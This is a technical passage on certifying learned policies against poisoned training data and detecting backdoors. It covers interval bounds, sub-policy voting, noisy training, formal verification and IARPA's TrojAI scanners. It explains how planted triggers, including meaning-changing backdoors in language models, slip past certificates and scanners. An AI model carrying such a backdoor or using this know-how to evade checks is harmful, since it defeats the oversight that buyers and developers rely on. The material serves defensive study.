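The most damaging scenario to falsify can differ from one parameter to another, and the method lets the attacker falsify a different set for each, although a real attack must use one set for all of them. Suppose half of the 1,000 honest scenarios contribute $(1,\,0.6,\,0)$ and half contribute $(0.2,\,-0.2,\,0)$. The average is $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0)$ as before, and replacing any scenario with $(-1,1,0)$ still lowers the margin by 0.0024, so an attack in the plain scene still takes 167 replacements. But the method lowers the first parameter by replacing scenarios from the first half and raises the second parameter by replacing scenarios from the second half. This gives a margin of $0.4-0.0032k$, so the method certifies only 124 replacements. A network with millions of parameters allows many more such impossible combinations.

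Long training makes this worse, even if no more false scenarios arrive. For example, a single parameter $\theta$ can learn the average of recorded numbers $y$ from the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, whose gradient is $\theta-y$. Each step turns $\theta$ into $(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha y$, so the gap between a clean and a poisoned run is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. The interval method combines the highest $\theta$ with the lowest gradient, although the two can't occur together, so the width of its interval is multiplied by $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and an initial width of 0.01, the true gap after 50 clean steps is about 0.00005, while the interval is 1.17 wide.

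The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers, because every layer multiplies one interval by another. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often needed larger batches or fewer passes over the data than developers normally use. If a policy has to train for thousands of steps, its box may be valid but too wide to certify anything.

The method adds to the problem by allowing $k$ false scenarios in every batch, because it does not track how many the attacker has already used. A certificate for $k$ per batch still holds for $k$ in the whole data set, even if they all fall into one batch, but the proof has to cover an attack many times larger.

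If the attacker cannot see or influence the order of the data, a developer can recover some of the loss by accepting a small risk. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), an extended account of the method, suggests a statistical limit on how many false scenarios fall into one batch. Suppose 50 false scenarios are spread at random over ten batches of 10,000. Each batch contains five on average, and the chance that any batch contains more than 15 is below 0.02%. The developer could then certify for 15 per batch instead of 50, as long as every pass uses the same batches.

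### Exact bounds for small models

In the same paper, Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision the interval arithmetic loses, using a ten-parameter classifier trained on 128 examples, one of which could have a false label. For comparison, they described the whole training run as a set of equations and inequalities and used an optimisation program to find the smallest and largest possible value of each parameter. The exact version includes yes-or-no variables for which label is false and which parts of the model are active. Approximate versions simplify the yes-or-no variables, the products of unknown quantities, or both.

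| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Both simplified | 207.7 | 157 |
| Only products simplified | 16.6 | 9,020 |
| Exact | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The interval method gave a box 22 times as wide as necessary. Training on all 128 possible data sets confirmed that the exact bounds were tight, because some false label pushed the parameter to each end of each interval. With one false label, a developer could skip the proof and train 128 times, but this quickly becomes impractical with more false labels, since there are about 265 million ways to choose five labels out of 128.

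Even an exact box gives slightly weaker guarantees than it could, because no single data set pushes every parameter to its limit at once. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this last source of looseness by replacing the box with one optimisation problem that covers the attack, the training run and the test. Any solution the program finds is a working attack, and any upper limit it proves is a certificate. When the value of the best solution equals the upper limit, the answer is exact, so the method is both sound and complete. It doesn't need clipping, but false examples must lie within a fixed range. This condition is reasonable for a camera, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum.

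The exact method is limited to small problems. All the models had a single linear layer, and the training sets had between 80 and 320 examples. In a task with 100 examples, the program found the exact answer within an hour only if fewer than six labels could be false. With six or more, its certificates were still valid but looser. Earlier methods, including the interval version of Abstract Gradient Training, guaranteed an accuracy of 0% in all these experiments, partly because each false example had a large effect in such small data sets. The exact method is therefore useful for finding where the faster methods lose precision, but it is far from certifying a network that reads camera images.

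### Policies that gather their own data

All these proofs compare training on one fixed data set with training on another. That suits imitation learning, where the recorded scenes and the operator's choices exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. One false scenario early in training may make the vehicle turn left where it would have turned right. The next 1,000 observations are then true but differ from those in the clean run, so a proof based on the number of changed scenarios has to count 1,001. To avoid this, the proof would have to bound how the simulator responds to every policy in the box at every step.

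Two papers from 2025 cover parts of the problem. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* covers policies trained on a fixed dataset. It defines two guarantees for a poisoning attack of a given size, one for the action the policy takes in a particular situation and one for its expected total reward. The action guarantee is the relevant one for target choice, because a policy can collect a high total reward and still pick the wrong object in a few scenes. The reward guarantee also applies to an average over the randomness in training, so the policy a developer installs may do worse.

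Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a learner that updates its parameters after every new data point, while an attacker watches and reacts. Each point is false with probability $q$, and the attacker picks the false points $z$ from an allowed set $\mathcal A$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the attacker's gain when the parameters are $\theta$, and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the attacker's average gain in the long run is at most

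$$\sup_{\theta,\;z\in\mathcal A}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z\big]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

The method depends on choosing $\lambda$ well. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity whose average over honest points is 0 by moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new point. False points can be at most 1, and the attacker wants a high estimate, so $\ell(\theta)=\theta$. With $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\eta$, everything in the bracket cancels except $qz$. If 5% of the points are false, the estimate can therefore average at most 0.05 however the attacker reacts, and an attacker who always sends 1 achieves exactly that average.

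Bose and colleagues worked out bounds of this kind for estimating an average and for two-class linear classifiers. In their setting, the honest data come from the same distribution whatever the learner's current parameters are, so the difficulty with reinforcement learning remains. It is unclear whether anyone has proved parameter bounds for a policy that gathers its own data.

A developer can avoid this difficulty by generating all simulated scenarios in advance with a fixed policy and training on the stored file. The proof then applies in principle, but a tampered simulator like the one in the Daze attack would corrupt far more trials than any of these certificates could tolerate when the changes can be of any size.

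### What the proof takes for granted

The data set $D$ in the proof is the one the developer has, which may already contain false scenarios. The certificate is still useful if at most $k$ scenarios in $D$ are false. Correcting them changes at most $k$ scenarios, so the box also contains the parameters that clean data would have produced. If all parameters in the box lead to the same choice, a policy trained on clean data would make that choice too.

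The guarantee holds only if $k$ is at least the number of false scenarios. Suppose an intruder has replaced 300 of the 1,000 scenarios with ones that contribute $(-1,1,1)$. The parameters are then $(0.12,\,0.44,\,0.3)$, and the marked decoy leads the right target by 0.62. A developer who assumes at most 100 false scenarios gets 0.6 from the simple bound of $0.006k$, and can therefore prove that no such attack would change this choice. The reasoning is valid, but it certifies the wrong target because the assumption about $k$ is false. The developer cannot detect this error from the calculation, and so needs outside evidence for $k$, such as provenance records.

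Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two certificates. A prediction is certified stable if it is the same for every parameter value in the box, and certified correct if it also matches the known right answer. Nobody has labelled the right target in a new scene, so the vehicle can have only the stability certificate. That certificate doesn't help if the policy learned the wrong target from true scenarios, because every policy in the box may then seek gravel instead of the drum.

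The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot change the initial parameters, the order of the data or the training settings. It holds for only one choice of these, so a run with a different random order needs its own proof. It does not cover the compromised components and edited parameter files described earlier. In the retinal and steering tasks, the proof started from a network that had already been trained, so every policy in the box would have inherited any fault in that network.

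Under these assumptions, the vehicle could still use the box after training. It could store $\theta^L$ and $\theta^U$ and compute bounds on the scores for each new scene, which takes about four times the computation of an ordinary decision with plain interval arithmetic. It could then abstain whenever the intervals of the two best objects overlap. With wide bounds it would abstain often, but it would do so in the scenes where a few false scenarios might have decided the outcome.

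If a policy learns from new recordings every month, the developer can start each proof from the previous month's box instead of a single set of parameters. The certificate then also covers false scenarios from all earlier months. But the intervals keep widening, and after enough months they will be too wide to certify anything. Training from scratch on all the recordings resets the width to zero, but the longer run also loosens the bounds.

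## Proofs about decisions when some training data is false

Bounds on the parameters loosen quickly, so a developer may prefer to let false scenarios change the parameters arbitrarily and prove something only about what the policy does. One way is to train many sub-policies on separate data and have them vote, so that each false scenario can corrupt only one of them. Another is to add random noise to training, which limits how much any one scenario can change the probability of getting a bad policy.

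### Letting 100 sub-policies vote

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi devised the voting method for classifiers, and *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended it to offline reinforcement learning. The developer divides the scenarios, here whole recorded trials, into separate parts and trains one sub-policy on each. A fixed formula assigns each scenario to a part using only that scenario's content, so adding or removing one scenario does not move the others. In use, each sub-policy votes for an object, and the vehicle steers towards the one with the most votes.

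Suppose that in some scene 70 of 100 sub-policies pick the right target and 30 pick the decoy. An injected scenario lands in one part and can change at most one vote. After 19 such changes the right target still leads by 51 to 49, and the twentieth can produce a tie. In general, a choice $a$ with $n_a$ votes survives

$$\bar K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-\max_{a'\neq a}\big(n_{a'}+\mathbf 1[a'<a]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

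changes, where $\mathbf 1[a'<a]$ is 1 if the rival $a'$ wins ties against $a$ and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is therefore 20 if the right target wins ties and 19 if the decoy does. Replacing a scenario counts as two changes, because the honest one leaves its part and the false one may land in another. Against replacements, then, this vote tolerates only nine or ten.

The proof assumes that one false scenario gives the attacker complete control of a sub-policy. Wu and colleagues proved that no larger guarantee is possible without knowing how the sub-policies learn, but for a particular learner the guarantee can be far too low. The averaging learner from the earlier calculations, trained as a single policy on 100,000 scenarios, withstands 16,666 replacements in the plain scene, and bounds on its parameters prove it. If the same learner is split into 100 sub-policies that all pick the right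 target, voting certifies at most 25 replacements. A real attack would need about 8,350, or 167 for each of half the sub-policies, which is still only half of what the single policy required. Voting is therefore a poor choice for a learner simple enough to analyse, but it works with any network and any training method.

It also covers backdoors even when the trigger is unknown, because the vehicle can count the votes in any scene it meets and abstain when the lead is too small.

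Errors with a common cause, such as the confused labels in fog or a tampered simulator, defeat the vote because they reach every part, so all 100 sub-policies may pick the decoy. A developer could group the scenarios by source, so that a dishonest supplier controls only one vote however many recordings it sends. The same proof applies as long as suppliers cannot disguise where a recording came from. But Wu and colleagues did not test this grouping, and a sub-policy would not be trained on the kinds of scene that its supplier did not record.

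### Wrong objects within the attacker's reach

The votes also show which alternatives an attacker could force. Wu and colleagues proved that with $K$ changes an action $a$ can win only if

$$\sum_{a'}\max\big\{n_{a'}-n_a-K+\mathbf 1[a'<a],\,0\big\}\ \le\ K .$$

An attacker who converts $K$ sub-policies brings $a$ to $n_a+K$ votes, and has to take those $K$ votes from rivals that would otherwise stay ahead of $a$.

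Suppose 60 sub-policies pick the right target, 30 the decoy and 10 a house, and that wrong objects win ties. At least 15 votes must change for the decoy to win, and at least 25 for the house. A developer who is confident that at most 20 injected scenarios are false can therefore exclude the house but not the decoy. For guidance, a separate tolerance for each wrong object may be more useful than a single one, because some wrong objects are much worse to hit than others.

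### Votes over several moments

Sub-policies often disagree just when a decision is most urgent, so Wu and colleagues also let them vote over several successive moments. In their example, six sub-policies choose between two actions. At the latest moment the vote is 3 to 3, so even if the tie goes the right way, one corrupted sub-policy can reverse it. Over the last seven moments, the right action leads by 30 votes, 36 to 6. A corrupted sub-policy can reduce that lead by at most 14, by switching its seven votes, so two of them cannot overturn it. A third version chooses how many recent moments to count by finding the number that gives the largest average lead. It tolerates only one corrupted sub-policy in the example, because an attack can also change that number.

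The experiments used the Atari games Breakout and Freeway (where the player crosses a busy road) and a simulated driving task called Highway. The table gives the average reward with 50 sub-policies and no poisoning.

| Task | One policy on all the data | Vote at each moment | Vote over four moments | Vote over up to five moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
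| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

Longer windows suit Freeway, where the best action is nearly always to move forward. In the other two tasks, the right action changes often, and old votes interfere with choosing it. Breakout rewards varied so much between runs that the loss from plain voting there is uncertain. A vehicle that follows one object probably resembles Freeway, since the right target seldom changes between camera frames, although a window would slow its response if the designated object changed.

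In Freeway with 30 sub-policies, plain voting tolerated an average of 9.6 to 9.9 changes out of a possible 15, depending on the learning algorithm. The certificates covered changes to at most about 0.02% of the 121,892 recorded trials in Freeway and 0.01% of the 209,049 in Breakout. More recordings would not have helped, because a vote among 50 sub-policies can never tolerate more than 25 changes.

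### Following every run an attacker could cause

An action certificate covers only one scene. If a wrong decision takes the vehicle somewhere new, the remaining certificates from the original run may cover scenes it never reaches. To bound the total reward, Wu and colleagues start from a fixed first situation, work out every action that $K$ changes could force there, follow each action to the next situation, and repeat. The lowest total reward on any branch is the guaranteed minimum.

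The search assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is true of some games but not of a vehicle in gusting wind. The number of branches can also grow exponentially, so the searches stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. According to *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, full games last 2,000 steps in Freeway and 600 in Breakout, and the shorter runs limited the reward COPA could certify to 5 and 2 points, respectively.

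### Limiting what one scenario can change

Computer scientists devised differential privacy to limit how much a published result can reveal about any one person in a data set. A training procedure $T$ that draws random numbers has this property if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one scenario and any set $S$ of policies,

$$\Pr[T(D')\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D)\in S]+\delta .$$

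The privacy parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that depend on the training procedure. A procedure that keeps the effect of any one person's record small also limits the effect of one false scenario to the same degree.

Let $S$ contain every policy that steers towards the decoy in a certain scene, and suppose that training on clean data produces such a policy 0.1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, each false scenario multiplies this chance by at most $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$. Ten multiply it by at most $e\approx2.72$, so the chance of the wrong target is at most about 0.27%. The bound rises to 15% for 50 false scenarios, and from 70 onwards it exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. Even a small $\delta$ matters for such rare errors. With $\delta=0.00001$, ten false scenarios could add another 0.016 percentage points.

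These percentages describe the outcome of training, not the behaviour of one vehicle over many trips. Every vehicle with the same parameter file makes the same choice in the same scene, so after an unlucky training run the whole fleet would steer towards the decoy in that scene. To support the 0.1% figure with 95% confidence, a developer would have to train about 3,000 policies on clean data without seeing the wrong choice once.

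To make training private, the developer clips the contribution of each scenario to a fixed size and adds random noise in proportion to that size at every step. In the multi-level method, the developer trains 50 policies with separate noise and lets them vote. Write $p_a$ for the probability that training produces a policy that prefers $a$. An attack can at worst lower $p_a$ and raise a rival's $p_b$ by the same factor. With $\delta=0$, the choice therefore survives $r$ changes if

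$$e^{-r\varepsilon}p_a>e^{r\varepsilon}p_b,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r<\frac{\ln(p_a/p_b)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $p_a=0.7$, $p_b=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this certifies only four changes, compared with 19 or 20 for the partition vote. The developer also does not know these probabilities exactly. If all 50 policies agree on one of three actions, the paper's formulas give only the bounds $p_a\ge0.852$ and $p_b\le0.148$ at 99.9% confidence. These bounds certify eight changes.

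The experimental results were much better than this, partly because the experiments used Rényi differential privacy, a variant that gives tighter limits over many training steps. In Freeway at noise level 2, the average certified number of altered trials was 58.7 with this variant and 0.7 with the ordinary definition. The next table gives results with one learning algorithm for attacks on whole trials.

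| Task | Method | Average reward | Mean tolerance | Largest tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 37 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
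| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

At similar reward, the noisy method tolerated up to five times as many changes as COPA in the most favourable Freeway scenes, and up to four times as many in the most favourable Breakout scenes. In an average Breakout scene, it tolerated 7.6 changes and COPA tolerated 6.6. COPA's certificates are certain, while the noisy method's hold with a stated confidence. COPA also counts a replaced trial as two changes and the noisy method counts it as one, so the comparison understates the noisy method's advantage against replacements.

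The paper's headline comparison, which concerns total reward, appears to show a much larger improvement. In Freeway, the noisy method guaranteed at least half the normal reward with 7.17% of trials poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA, a ratio of about 900. But these percentages seem to refer to data sets of very different sizes. The newer experiments used 976 Freeway trials, so 7.17% is about 70 trials, while COPA used 121,892, so 0.008% is about 10. Measured by the number of poisoned trials, the improvement is about sevenfold, which is still substantial.

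### The price of tolerance

Partition voting leaves each sub-policy with less data to train on. To tolerate 50 replacements, a developer needs at least 200 sub-policies that all agree, so each gets 500 scenarios from a collection of 100,000. If the votes split 70 to 30, the developer needs 500 sub-policies, with 200 scenarios each. The vehicle also has to run all of them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a Freeway run took 2.5 seconds with one policy and 79 seconds with 50 that voted over a flexible window.

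Noise instead reduces reward, by about 17% in both games at the levels that match COPA in the table. COPA's own losses were similar. Some learning algorithms lose much more. At noise level 2 in Breakout, a second algorithm's score fell from 389 points to 103, while the first still scored 268.

Both methods make it harder to learn from rare scenes, and better engineering cannot fully remove this limitation, because the proofs limit the influence of true and false recordings alike. Ten honest scenarios can change at most ten votes, the same limit that applies to ten false ones. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, ten honest recordings of an unusual protected building can raise the chance of the right response by a factor of at most 2.72. A developer who wants the policy to respond correctly to such a building needs many recordings of it, or a rule outside the learned policy.

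### Why a good average can include the wrong target

For noisy training, the guarantee on total reward follows from the same inequality as the guarantee on actions. Let $J$ be the expected total reward, $b$ the largest possible total, $\pi$ the policy from clean data and $\tilde\pi$ the policy after an attack. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ now describe the whole attack, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J(\pi)-b\,\delta\big).$$

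*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares this kind of bound, in its Rényi form, with actual attacks on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Without poisoning, the defended policy earned about 87 points. With false rewards in 10% of the trials, the guaranteed minimum was 48.8, and the policy actually earned 79.7 when the false rewards were random and 68.5 when they were reversed. At 20%, the guaranteed minimum was 23.2, and the policy earned 75.9 and 61.0, respectively. Some of the gap between the guaranteed and actual scores must come from the bound and some from the simple attacks, so a cleverer attacker could probably have done more damage.

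Suppose the fictional vehicle earns a reward of 1 for picking the right target and 0 for anything else, and a proof guarantees an average reward of 0.95. The vehicle could still pick the wrong object in one scene out of 20, and the attacker may have chosen which scenes. If a school appears in 1% of scenes, the vehicle could steer towards it every time and still meet the guarantee. Similarly, in the earlier maze experiments, complete failure on rare levels hardly lowered the average. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary operation does not lower the average at all, so no guarantee about ordinary reward, however high, can exclude it.

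A developer can get a stronger guarantee by bounding the rate of a specific failure instead of average success. In the earlier example with ten false scenarios, the policy picked the right target 99.9% of the time after clean training. Applying the inequality to success guarantees a rate of only $0.999/e$, or about 37%. Applying it to failure limits the failure rate to $0.001e$, or about 0.27%. The second bound is much tighter because the inequality lets a rate change by a factor of $e$, which is a small absolute change when the rate is already small.

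The drawback of action guarantees is that harmless changes count as failures. If two routes to the right target are equally good, a few false scenarios may switch the vehicle from one to the other, and an action certificate for steering commands would fail even though the switch did no harm. For target choice, it is therefore better to certify which object the vehicle picks than each turn it makes on the way.

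### Reconstructing the rewards before an attack

A defence can also rely on an assumption about how the attacker works, without any limit on how much data is false. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker who wants a policy $\pi^\dagger$ and makes the smallest change to the rewards that lets it beat every other policy by at least $\varepsilon$, much as in the optimisation problems described earlier. Here $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's margin, not a privacy parameter. Policies that the attacker had to make worse relative to $\pi^\dagger$ end up exactly $\varepsilon$ behind it, which gives the defender a clue.

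Write $\tilde R$ for the rewards the learner sees and $\psi^\pi(x,a)$ for the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in situation $x$. The true rewards must then have the form

$$R=\tilde R+\sum_{(x,a)}\alpha_{x,a}\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger_{x,a}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big),\qquad \alpha_{x,a}\ge 0,$$

where the sum covers those neighbours $\pi^\dagger_{x,a}$ that are exactly $\varepsilon$ behind. The defence picks the policy with the best worst case over all such rewards. Banihashem and colleagues proved that this policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the false ones.

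In a simple example, one choice is repeated, and the right target is worth 1, the decoy 0 and a third object 0.2. The attacker wants the decoy to appear better than the right target by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the right target's value to 0.45 and raises the decoy's to 0.55. A learner without a defence picks the decoy and earns 0. From the gap of exactly 0.1, the defended learner infers that the true values are $0.45+\alpha$ and $0.55-\alpha$ for some unknown $\alpha\ge0$. Always picking the right target guarantees only 0.45, so the defended learner picks each of the two half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 whatever $\alpha$ is.

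This is the best possible guarantee on average reward, and it halves the damage, but it is unacceptable for guidance because the vehicle would steer towards the decoy half the time.

In simulations, the defence also recovered only part of the lost performance. In a chain of four situations, the best policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards, the defended policy scored 0.03, and the attacker's policy scored −0.42, although the paper's caption appears to swap this last figure with the attacker's policy's score under the false rewards. In two larger tasks, the defended policy also clearly improved on the attacker's, provided the developer had not underestimated $\varepsilon$.

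That condition is essential. A developer who assumed a gap of at most 0.05 in the example would see 0.1, conclude that nobody had tampered and pick the decoy. Banihashem and colleagues proved that underestimating $\varepsilon$ always removes the protection completely, and they note that an attacker can exploit this by spending more effort to create a larger gap. If the developer overestimates $\varepsilon$, the learner may abandon the best policy when the rewards are genuine.

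Accidents do not follow the assumed pattern either. If a coding error reversed the signs of the three rewards, they would become −1, 0 and −0.2. The decoy would lead by 0.2, so a defence that allowed for gaps of up to 0.1 would accept the decoy. A defence that allowed for gaps of up to 0.2 would divide its choices between the decoy and the third object and never pick the right target.

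## Checking the finished policy for wrong behaviour

Guarantees based on the training process are of little use to a buyer who receives only a parameter file and cannot reconstruct how the supplier produced it. But the file completely determines the policy, so anyone who has it can compute the score of any object in any scene. In principle, this can expose any fault, whether an intruder planted it or a careless annotator caused it, but there are far too many possible scenes to try them all.

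### Proving one property for a whole region of scenes

Formal verification replaces trying scenes one by one with a proof about all of them. Someone first writes down a property and a region $X$ of scenes in which it should hold. For the fictional vehicle, the property could be that a protected object $p$ never outscores a permitted object $q$:

$$\max_{x\in X}\big(s_\theta(x,p)-s_\theta(x,q)\big)<0 .$$

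The proofs about training used interval arithmetic to handle varying parameters on a fixed scene. The same arithmetic can bound the finished policy's scores as the scene varies, with the parameters fixed.

In the calculation with 1,000 scenarios, the poisoned policy has parameters $(0.4112,\,0.2944,\,0.118)$ after 118 replacements. The right target scores 0.4112, and a decoy whose mark is visible to a degree $m$ between 0 and 1 scores $0.2944+0.118m$. If the region contains only unmarked decoys, the highest decoy score is 0.2944, below the right target's score, so the proof succeeds and the backdoor goes unnoticed. If the region includes every value of $m$, the highest decoy score is 0.4124, which exceeds the right target's score. The proof then fails, and the calculation also produces a counterexample, a decoy with the mark fully visible. The buyer can therefore find the backdoor without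 suspecting this particular mark, provided the region includes marked objects.

The same method finds accidental errors. The two policies described earlier scored every drum and crate identically, although one gave roundness a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. A drum scores 1 under both. If the region covers objects without lids and with a roundness of up to 1, both policies pass, because no such object outscores a drum. If it extends to a roundness of 1.5, a bollard scores 1.35 under the first policy and 0.15 under the second, so only the first fails. A buyer who copied the region from the simulator would leave out the same objects that the simulator did, so it is safer to use the full range of values that the sensors can report.

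The property can also be incomplete. A proof that the vehicle never prefers a school to a drum does not cover hospitals. Nor does it cover scenes without a drum, where the vehicle may steer towards the school because nothing else scores higher. To exclude that, the buyer needs a second property, such as that every protected object scores below the minimum the vehicle requires to avoid aborting.

### Larger networks and camera images

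With a weighted sum of features, the worst scene lies at a corner of the region and is easy to find. Neural networks are harder, because many of their neurons pass on a signal $u$ if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Suppose the right target's lead is

$$1.5-\max(0,u)-\max(0,-u),$$

where $u$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. At most one of the two neurons is active, so the lead never falls below 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons separately, allows both to output 1, and gives a lower bound of $-0.5$, which proves nothing. If the verifier handles positive and negative $u$ as two cases, it gets the exact answer. But 50 neurons that can each be on or off give up to $2^{50}$ cases, about $10^{15}$. Verification programs rule out most cases early, yet no known method avoids this growth for every network. The width of the region matters as well as the size of the network, since fewer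 neurons switch on or off within a narrow region.

It is also hard to define the set of camera images that a check should cover. Even a small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 input values, and nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a school. Verifiers therefore often start from one recorded image and let every pixel vary slightly. This covers sensor noise, but not a mark on an object, which changes a few pixels a great deal. A proof can fail even for slight variation, as in the retinal experiment by Sosnin and colleagues.

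A verifier could instead let a square of 10 by 10 pixels take any colours. The square has 8,281 possible positions in the image, and a separate proof for each position would cover every mark that fits inside the square. However, these proofs would apply to only one image, and the next frame from a moving vehicle is a different image.

Developers can make verification easier by dividing the work between two networks. The first recognises objects and describes each by a few numbers, and the second, which is much smaller, chooses between them. A proof covering a wide range of inputs is realistic for the second network, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate. If false scenarios taught the first network to describe a school as a drum, the vehicle would head for the school even though the proof about the second network was correct.

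### Scanning for a backdoor nobody has described

A scanner examines a network and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor of some kind, without needing a specified property to check. IARPA tested this approach on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) repeats an example from the programme's summary: a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could contain a backdoor that makes it classify a soldier with a particular insignia as a civilian.

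The test teams trained 19,264 networks, ranging from tiny controllers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and about half had backdoors. In each round they published some networks and identified which had backdoors, so that research groups could develop scanners, and kept other networks secret. The groups submitted their software to NIST, which ran it on isolated machines without an internet connection so that no one could inspect the secret networks by hand.

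The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The most successful method was trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the network give one particular answer. The table shows the best result Reese and colleagues list for it in each round.

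| Networks scanned | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text classifiers and other language tools | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents in a grid world | 2 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These results come from the 17 rounds in which the method worked acceptably, so they overstate the performance a buyer can expect. The perfect score for large language models comes from a round with only 12 secret models, whose backdoors produced a fixed response to a fixed phrase. Scanners could exploit the models' tendency to complete the phrase when given its first word. The designers then switched to backdoors that change the meaning of an answer, for example by adding an advertisement for an invented product. In the later round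 on instruction-following models, AUC fell below 0.6.

The other main method, weight analysis, checks the parameters for statistical anomalies without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when clean and backdoored examples are available for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Scanners also did worse on networks unlike those they were built for. The test teams ran scanners from each of three image classification rounds on the networks from the other two. One group's scanner did well on the December 2020 networks but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another group's later scanners did well in two of the rounds and moderately in the third, so some progress is possible. Reese and colleagues show this comparison in coloured charts without stating detection rates. The groups had to do substantial new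 work for a different kind of network, such as a language model instead of an image classifier.

### Agents that pursued the wrong object

Some of the TrojAI networks were trained by reinforcement learning, and two of their tasks resemble the fictional vehicle's choice more closely than the earlier poisoning experiments do. In the first, an agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object from two at the end. If the walls show a certain pattern of colours, the backdoored agent goes to the one that doesn't match. In the second, a simulated wheeled robot uses laser ranging to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects move around. If these objects move in a certain formation, the backdoored robot pursues the obstacle.

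The designers created both backdoors by reversing the reward whenever the cue was present. These agents are therefore direct evidence that false training feedback can redirect a learned policy from one object to another while it still steers competently. The evidence comes only from simulation, and the agents did not use a camera.

Scanners detected most of these backdoors. In the corridor task, with 48 secret agents, the 17 scanners that met the quality threshold, an AUC of at least 0.85, averaged 0.947. In the robot task, with 80 agents, eight scanners met the threshold and averaged 0.950, and the best reached 0.999. Because these averages exclude scanners below the threshold, they don't represent a typical attempt.

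Competent agents were harder to classify. In the robot task, scanners correctly classified 84% of agents that succeeded in at least 98.5% of trials in one of the test environments, and 94% of the rest. In the corridor task, the difference in accuracy between high-reward and low-reward agents was similar. Buyers would want a competent policy, so they would face the harder cases.

Two other differences would probably make the results worse for a guidance policy. The research groups had dozens of sample agents from the same task, about half of them with backdoors, while a buyer may have a single file and nothing to compare it with. The groups' agents were also small and had simple inputs.

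Even a good scanner leaves doubt when backdoors are rare. If ten of 1,000 policies are backdoored, a scanner that flags 90% of backdoored policies and 10% of clean ones will flag nine backdoored policies and 99 clean ones. A flagged policy is therefore still more than 90% likely to be clean. For an unflagged policy, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is useful but far from proof that the policy is clean.

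Some false alarms may still deserve attention. Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop "natural Trojans" without an attacker, when they learn a misleading shortcut such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Someone could exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger. A scan of the fictional vehicle might therefore reveal that it follows gravel instead of drums. The buyer could not tell from this whether an attack or an error was the cause, but the policy would be unfit for use either way.

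Finding a backdoor does not mean that the buyer can remove it. The programme judged repairs by the share of successful attacks they prevented, multiplied by the share of normal performance they preserved. Suppose a repair reduces an attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and normal accuracy from 97% to 92%. Its score is

$$\frac{90-9}{90}\times\frac{92}{97}\approx0.85,$$

although the trigger still works about one time in eleven. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved.

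### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

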